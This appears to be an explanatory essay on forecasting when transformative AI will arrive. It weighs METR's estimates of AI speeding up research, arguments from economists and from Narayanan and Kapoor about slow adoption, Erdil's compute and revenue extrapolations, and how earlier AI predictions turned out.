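People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Some of the extra output is work that people would not have bothered to do without AI. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

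A controlled trial would be better but has become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers were refusing to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI. Developers in the trial were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR believes these results are too low because those who expected the most help from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up.

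Even a large error in the estimate of the current speed-up may not move the forecast date very far. In August, Lifland and colleagues assumed that the speed-up minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current twofold speed-up in coding, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting from the trial's speed-up of 1.2, it has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings and gives spring 2029.

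The doubling time is harder to defend, because it too comes partly from staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported a rise from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. If they exaggerated by the same proportion each time, their answers would still show fast growth. But if they exaggerated more as the models improved and their enthusiasm grew, their answers overstate the growth.

### One company's redacted evidence

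Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but outsiders still can't check the 80% share or judge how well the evidence supports it.

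METR also faced possible conflicts of interest and limits on what it could check. It acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion is wrong, and METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

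METR's staff had not initially expected a large effect, either. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, whose equation Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. OpenAI's pretraining record also shows a sharp acceleration since February 2026, although OpenAI may have been catching up after a slow period. The evidence makes it likely that AI has sped up research at Anthropic somewhat, but it leaves the amount very uncertain and shows little about other companies.

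### What a faster pace does to the date

Suppose a forecaster believes that transformative AI needs another 20 years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The table shows when it would arrive, counting from December 2026 and ignoring delays outside the laboratory.

| Progress still needed at the old pace | 1.4 times the old pace | Twice the old pace | Three times the old pace | Twice the old pace at first, with the pace doubling every two years |
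|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | early 2034 | end of 2031 | spring 2030 | late 2029 |
| 20 years | early 2041 | end of 2036 | summer 2033 | spring 2031 |
| 30 years | spring 2048 | end of 2041 | end of 2036 | early 2032 |

How much progress a forecaster thinks remains still matters a great deal if the pace stays constant, but if the pace keeps doubling, even someone who thinks 30 years of progress remain gets a date well before 2035. Whether the pace can keep rising depends on *d* and *g*, and one year of faster progress at one company is not enough to measure them.

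A forecaster should also avoid counting AI's acceleration of research twice. METR's recent doubling time for task length, about three and a half months, probably already reflects some help from AI, so a forecaster who starts from that figure should add only future increases in the acceleration.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

Panels that forecast before this evidence appeared expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a LEAP survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, that was only five of the 15 problems, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was, but the experts had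 expected it to take five years.

LEAP also asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion, which would be a sign that AI could do most of a company's work. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032. Experts also expected recent entrants to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some attributed the lower share to AI, while others pointed to the wider economy.

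In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with efficiency gains from better algorithms. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up at one company, but that estimate was measured against a more recent period and does not settle whether the threefold acceleration will occur.

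Both groups then gave new forecasts, assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable. With so few participants, though, one or two people could shift a median considerably.

The groups disagreed far more about what would follow outside the laboratory. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical barriers, technical barriers and human intervention to stop faster AI research from changing the world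 so quickly.

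## Allow for what could delay the date beyond 2035

Like the superforecasters, many economists and computer scientists expect the world outside the laboratory to change slowly. They accept that AI is improving fast but think its effects will take decades.

### From invention to everyday use

The best-known argument of this kind is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations taking up the products and changing how they work). Different limits apply to the speed of each, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not speed up innovation or adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so a "normal"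 technology can still have major effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The dispute is therefore about when, rather than whether, AI will transform the economy.

In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares the spread of AI to the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920. Owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. If AI spread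 at the same pace, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, it would be about halfway in 2060.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to a technology is different from using it. A company may be slow to use a new AI model even if it could start on the day the model comes out, without rebuilding anything. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

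Those figures are old, and programmers have since adopted AI much faster. In a note on Anthropic's published record of how much of its research it has automated, Narayanan says that many companies and teams now have AI write essentially all their code, which people only hoped for or feared a year earlier. Programmers can test code easily and undo most mistakes, so hospitals and courts will probably take longer to adopt AI. If AI becomes able to do most office work in 2030, adoption can take no more than five years if the economy is to change by 2035.

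Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself without people. Even then, they expect the main obstacles to remain, because these lie outside the AI systems. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious, and a more capable model would not change the procurement rules.

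In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly while people and organisations set the pace of change. They also report that when they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. Epoch AI's trial with its own staff's work suggests the same.

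Two weeks later Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030. The two sides now describe current AI similarly but disagree about how long its limitations will last. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

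### The tasks that remain

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. If AI does a share *s* of a job instantly and at no cost, and the rest takes as long as before, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. The limit is 2 times if AI does half the job, as with the researcher who spends half the day coding, 10 times if it does 90%, and 100 times if it does 99%. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links.

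Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the American economy. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of every task but one. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so most growth has come from handing more tasks to machines. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened.

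The two economists then project the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, because the last weak links have to be automated first.

These dates deserve less confidence than the reasoning behind them. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable only after 2100.

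Others dispute the pace of automation. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth rises to 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones does.

Weak links are a better argument against explosive growth than against the 10% that Ana and Ben are betting on. For the economy to grow by 10% in a year instead of the usual 3%, AI would have to take over about 6.4% of all work that year, since 1/(1 − 0.064) × 1.03 ≈ 1.10. After seven such years in a row, AI would have taken over a bit more than a third of all work. But the formula assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over moves at once to the work that remains. An accountant can't become a nurse in a few months, so slow retraining could keep growth below 10% even if AI were good enough to do the work.

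Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the dangers of AI may arrive before its benefits. Growth requires automating nearly every link in the economy, but someone who misuses an AI that excels at software can do enormous damage by breaking one, such as the financial system.

### More code and slightly more software

Programming is the best test so far, because AI is further ahead there than in most work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer,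 and agents that work alone.

| What the developers produced | Level after adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between the two, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. For example, if AI output and human effort had equal weight and human effort stayed fixed, unlimited code would raise overall output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

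Users have gained even less. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

For a forecast about 2035, the trend across generations of coding tools matters more than the 30% increase in releases. Line completion alone raised releases by about 10%, so the effect has roughly tripled in four years. A count of releases misses improvements within each release, and the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, anyone who expected automated coding to transform the software industry within a year was wrong. Narayanan expects other office jobs to follow the same course, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work between tasks. People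 would then remain the bottleneck unless AI learns to do that work too.

### Erdil's forecast for remote work

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) extrapolates revenue instead of ability. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, 20 years from April 2025. This is a demanding milestone, since Erdil confirmed in an interview with Patel that month that it meant "literally everything" a person can do remotely. In the same interview, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu put the date about five years earlier.

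Erdil estimates that the world's remote jobs pay about $20 trillion a year, and assumes that AI will earn about that much once it does all of them. Erdil uses the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a proxy for the industry's revenue. If those sales keep growing at the same percentage rate, they will reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, or about 2033. But since early 2023 they had grown by a roughly constant amount, and at that pace they would take centuries to get there. Erdil's own forecast falls between these two dates.

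Even a mild slowdown pushes this date past 2035. Seven doublings that take a year each would end in the spring of 2032. If the first takes a year and each later one takes a fifth longer than the one before, they take almost 13 years and end in early 2038. Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice in the 25 years after the dotcom crash.

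The $20 trillion threshold is probably too high, though, because companies will switch to AI mostly to save on wages. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, the industry would need only $2 trillion, which takes 3.3 fewer doublings.

A shortage of computing power could also delay the date. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at tasks that require a series of actions. Their advantage is smaller on tasks closer to what brains evolved to do, so Erdil expects that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. Erdil's natural marker for the change is when AI chips match all the human brains in the world, at about 10^25 operations a second. Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, so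 the total has to grow 2,500-fold from that level.

Erdil's 20-year projection implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year. If the total instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, it reaches the marker in mid-2033. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens this part of the case, unless growth in chip sales slows soon.

Erdil's doubts about AI speeding up its own development have held up better. In 2025, Erdil estimated a 10% or so chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled while the supply of chips was growing, which is far short of the speedup Erdil described.

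Erdil also estimated about a 30% chance of full automation of remote work by 2035. That is much closer to Ana's 40% than to Ben's 5%, even though people cite the forecast as a case for long timelines.

### Money and electricity

Chip sales can grow 2.5-fold a year only while someone pays for them. Erdil estimated in 2025 that AI earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to an H100, a widely used Nvidia model, and that this figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT was released. An H100 then cost roughly $30,000, not including the building and electricity needed to run it. Investors were therefore paying for future earnings, and they could stop if those earnings didn't come.

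AI would still advance after a crash, because researchers would keep their existing chips. Suppose computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as in the recent estimates. If a crash stopped the growth in computing power for three years and slowed algorithmic gains to threefold a year, AI would advance at about 40% of its usual rate, and the three years would delay it by less than two. A crash on its own would therefore move a forecast of 2031 to 2033, but it would move a forecast of 2034 to about 2036, past the 2035 cutoff.

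Electricity is a harder limit. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so enough of them to reach Erdil's marker would use 14 terawatts, about four times the world's present electricity consumption. If chips became 40% more efficient every year until mid-2033, they would still use about 0.8 terawatts, nearly a quarter of what the world uses now. Most of the increase would come near the end. In the last year alone, AI would need about 350 gigawatts more, two and a half times the growth in the world's electricity supply in 2024.

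It is hard to see how anyone could build that much so quickly, so growth in computing will probably slow before it reaches the marker. But automating AI research, or even most office work, would take far fewer chips than matching every brain on Earth.

### Robots, laboratories and trials

Even AI that thinks well would need robots to do physical work such as laying bricks. Factories now make about 90 million motor vehicles a year. At that rate, making a billion general-purpose robots would take 11 years. But a robot could work around the clock, so each might replace three or four people, and making enough robots to do a billion people's work would then take only about three years. Before production can start, someone has to design a good enough robot and build the factories. Machines are therefore very unlikely to do nearly all physical work by 2035, even if office work is automated quickly.

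Experiments also take time. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to go from early demonstrations to public roads. AI may find a promising drug in a week, but companies commonly need six years or more to test it in people. A drug that AI designs in 2030 might therefore not reach patients until 2036 or later.

Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a starting point for asking which parts of the testing could go faster. The Covid-19 vaccines are an encouraging precedent, since regulators authorised the first ones within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Their trials had thousands of volunteers, a great deal of public money and a disease spreading fast enough to give quick results. Few drug trials have all three, and a trial that has to find out whether patients are alive after five years must run for at least that long.

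Physical delays are a strong reason to doubt predicted dates for robots and cures, but a weaker one for AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also choose to slow AI development. Amodei has published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that it sets out five things AI legislation should include and some steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. A slowdown is no longer a fringe idea now that the head of a leading developer is calling for the industry to pace itself. But a company or country that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its competitors.

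Whether a delay pushes transformative AI past 2035 depends on how long the delay lasts and how close transformative AI already is. A two-year pause would move its arrival from 2031 to 2033, which is still before 2035, or from 2034 to 2036, which is not. Laws that only require reports or audits would probably delay it by months.

How long a limit delays AI also depends on what it restricts. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations and algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer could stay within the cap and train a system that would need more than 200 times that much computation today. The cap would have to fall every year to hold AI at its current level. Narayanan would rather regulate AI that improves itself in a closed loop without people, which he considers more tractable than computing thresholds. If that worked, it would prevent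 the acceleration that many of the earliest forecasts depend on.

### Ten steps multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) combined most of these delays in one calculation. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. For the contest, AGI meant AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already in use on a large scale.

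| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| The AI costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
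| Caution prompted by AI itself does not delay it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

No single row looks absurd, but multiplying ten such probabilities will nearly always give a tiny product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this. They defend the method by saying that they tried to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and that they chose steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI.

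It is very hard to estimate each step's chance properly, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose ten steps each have a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all ten is 2.8%. Now suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 70% chance on its own, but the chance of all ten is about 30% (0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.45^10). Each success makes fast progress more likely, so the chances of later steps should rise towards 95%. A forecaster who uses 70% for every step underestimates the chance of all ten by a factor of about ten.

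The steps in the table are linked in the same way. AI that learned faster than people would probably help to make itself cheaper and to design robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of these effects, such as faster construction of chip factories, but doubted that AI would speed up hardware much. The last five rows also have a timing problem. Their probabilities multiply to 38%, so the chance of AGI by 2043 would be only 38% even if every technical step were certain. But a five-year war could prevent AGI by 2043 only if AGI would otherwise have arrived after 2038. If the technical steps succeed early, most derailments would not delay AGI past 2043.

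Alternative routes also raise the total probability. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36%. For instance, AI might not have to learn faster than a person if one copy could learn a job slowly and then share what it learned with thousands of others. The automated science Karnofsky describes could also transform the economy without meeting the contest's definition.

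Some of the steps look very different in late 2026. The 16% chance for cost rests on an estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, about 100,000 to a million times as many as Cotra and Erdil assume. On that estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could have run 4 to 40 human-level workers. The AI that now completes day-long software tasks serves huge numbers of people at once, so it must use a tiny fraction of that computation for each of them. Full AGI might still need much more. Raising the 16% to 80% would multiply the final probability by five, to 2%.

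Companies have partly achieved the second step as well. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise many tasks in parallel, which works well when a computer can check the results, but models still can't learn a job over months as a new employee does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI might need anywhere from about 100,000 silicon wafers, enough for some six million H100s, to a billion wafers. Chip production has already passed the low end of that range but is nowhere near the high end. None of the five derailments has stopped AI development so far, although most of the period to 2043 is still to come.

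Robotics is the step with the most work left. Someone forecasting AGI under LEAP's definition, which excludes physical work, can leave out the robotics row.

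## Check how earlier forecasts turned out

Since 1950, people have predicted dates for human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed. Nearly all the early predicted dates were too early. Since about 2022, AI has more often advanced faster than forecast.

### The early dates

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would be able to pass for a person in at least 30% of five-minute typed conversations. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that before the end of the century someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The table also includes a prediction about chess by Simon and Allen Newell.

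| Prediction | Years allowed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer passes for human in 30% of short conversations | 50 | 74 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 10 | 39 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 20 | 61 so far |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 35 | 61 so far |

Turing was right about the hardware. He assumed a memory of about a billion binary digits, and ordinary home computers had roughly that much by 2000, but nobody knew how to program one to hold the conversation. Forecasts that use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive could fail in the same way. Good's failure counts for less than Simon's, because Good claimed only that the machine was more likely than not to be built. Someone who makes many predictions with 55% confidence should expect almost half of them to fail.

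It was also hard to know at the time whom to believe. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) looks back at the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped for significant progress from one summer's work. The organisers were leading researchers with a plan, and their estimate would have seemed the most reliable available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whose attacks antagonised the field, turned out to be much closer to the truth.

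Armstrong and his co-authors also had volunteers grade the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own grades for them were very inaccurate. Armstrong and his co-authors take this as a reason to doubt his later predictions. It is also a reason to be wary of any forecaster who grades their own work. Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass a much longer version of Turing's test by 2029, is still unresolved.

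### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Famous predictions may be unusual. For a broader sample, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions most often placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

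They had good reasons to expect this. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years learns nothing from the result for 20 years. They also distinguish grind from insight. A manager can estimate how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. For example, mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers and dates from 1859.

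In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys of AI researchers, found that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. She explains on the AI Impacts blog that the published spreadsheet had a column for how each predictor had arrived at the date, but none for whether the predictor was an expert. One of the eight possible entries in that column was "expert authority", which appeared 62 times, exactly the number of supposed experts. The entry seems to have meant that the date came from an expert's unexplained intuition, so an AI researcher who used a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert.

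Kurzweil, Good and three others were in both comparison groups, because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

| Predictors | Date 10–25 years ahead | Date more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
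| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictors | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts clearly differ, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The difference doesn't show that any group is accurate. People who think AGI is near are more likely to spend their careers on it, so the first row may reflect who chose the job rather than what they learned from it.

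Dates about 20 years ahead remain popular after the correction, except among "everyone else". The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1950 or later could have failed by 2012 only if its date was at most 62 years ahead, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short timelines.

In 2016, ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2023, respondents gave the same chance by 2047, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 24. If AI were always 20 years away in these forecasts, as a sceptic might say, the predicted date would have moved seven years later instead.

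### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

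If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 (8.6/2.3). But anyone who often gives events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored all 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall. Many of those questions were not about AI. They also covered bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

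The tournament also produced dates for "advanced AI". This meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035, and the experts' was 2046, as reported by Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

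The participants seem to have put less care into the distant questions. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill at short-range political questions carries over to technology or to distant dates.

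AI researchers made a larger error. The ESPAI, a survey of more than 1,000 of them in December 2024, included a question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI solved one of the seven, about the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

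Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Even so, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and has since compared its forecasts with the results. Todd's own forecasts, shown in two of the rows, were more optimistic than those of most panelists.

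| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
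| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. First, early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. Second, Todd treated every percentage point on a test as an equal step. But a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores have barely risen may be only a few years from being solved.

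The table is limited evidence because Todd scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and it covers only 18 months. Most of the forecasts were too slow because of the same surge in AI ability, so they are not independent evidence. Not every forecast was too slow. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Like most forecasters, Todd also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

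Forecasters who follow AI closely did better on the tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the level of a human expert, they predicted 1.1 and the best system scored 1.13. They overestimated the score on a test of fixing software bugs (forecast 88%, result 81%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%).

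These forecasters did much worse at predicting outcomes other than test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. But even from the correct value, the tripling they expected would have produced only about $19 billion, while revenue actually rose 4.8-fold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

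An older survey also suggests that experts don't always underestimate how fast AI will progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the 32 milestones in Grace's first survey, six years after researchers answered it. It finds that their median dates were about right overall, though whether AI has reached a milestone is often a matter of opinion. Researchers whose forecasts are reasonably accurate on average over six years can still be badly wrong about a subject where progress suddenly speeds up, as it did in mathematics in 2026.

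### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about interpreting images and that he got the timing wrong. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so hospitals might still have needed them even if AI had become better at reading scans.

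More recent predictions of this kind come largely from people who run or promote AI companies. The forum writer jessicata collects public predictions about AI and grades them each year. Most of the predictions about 2025 had AI progressing faster than it did.

- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. jessicata marks this mostly false.
- In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't, on any reading that would have mattered to programmers.
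- An AI commentator gave a new agent called Manus six months to replace half of all white-collar jobs.
- Another predicted a score of 75% by the end of the year on a very hard general test, and the best system got about 37%.

Some pessimistic predictions came true. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and jessicata judged that none did. Marcus did less well on mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

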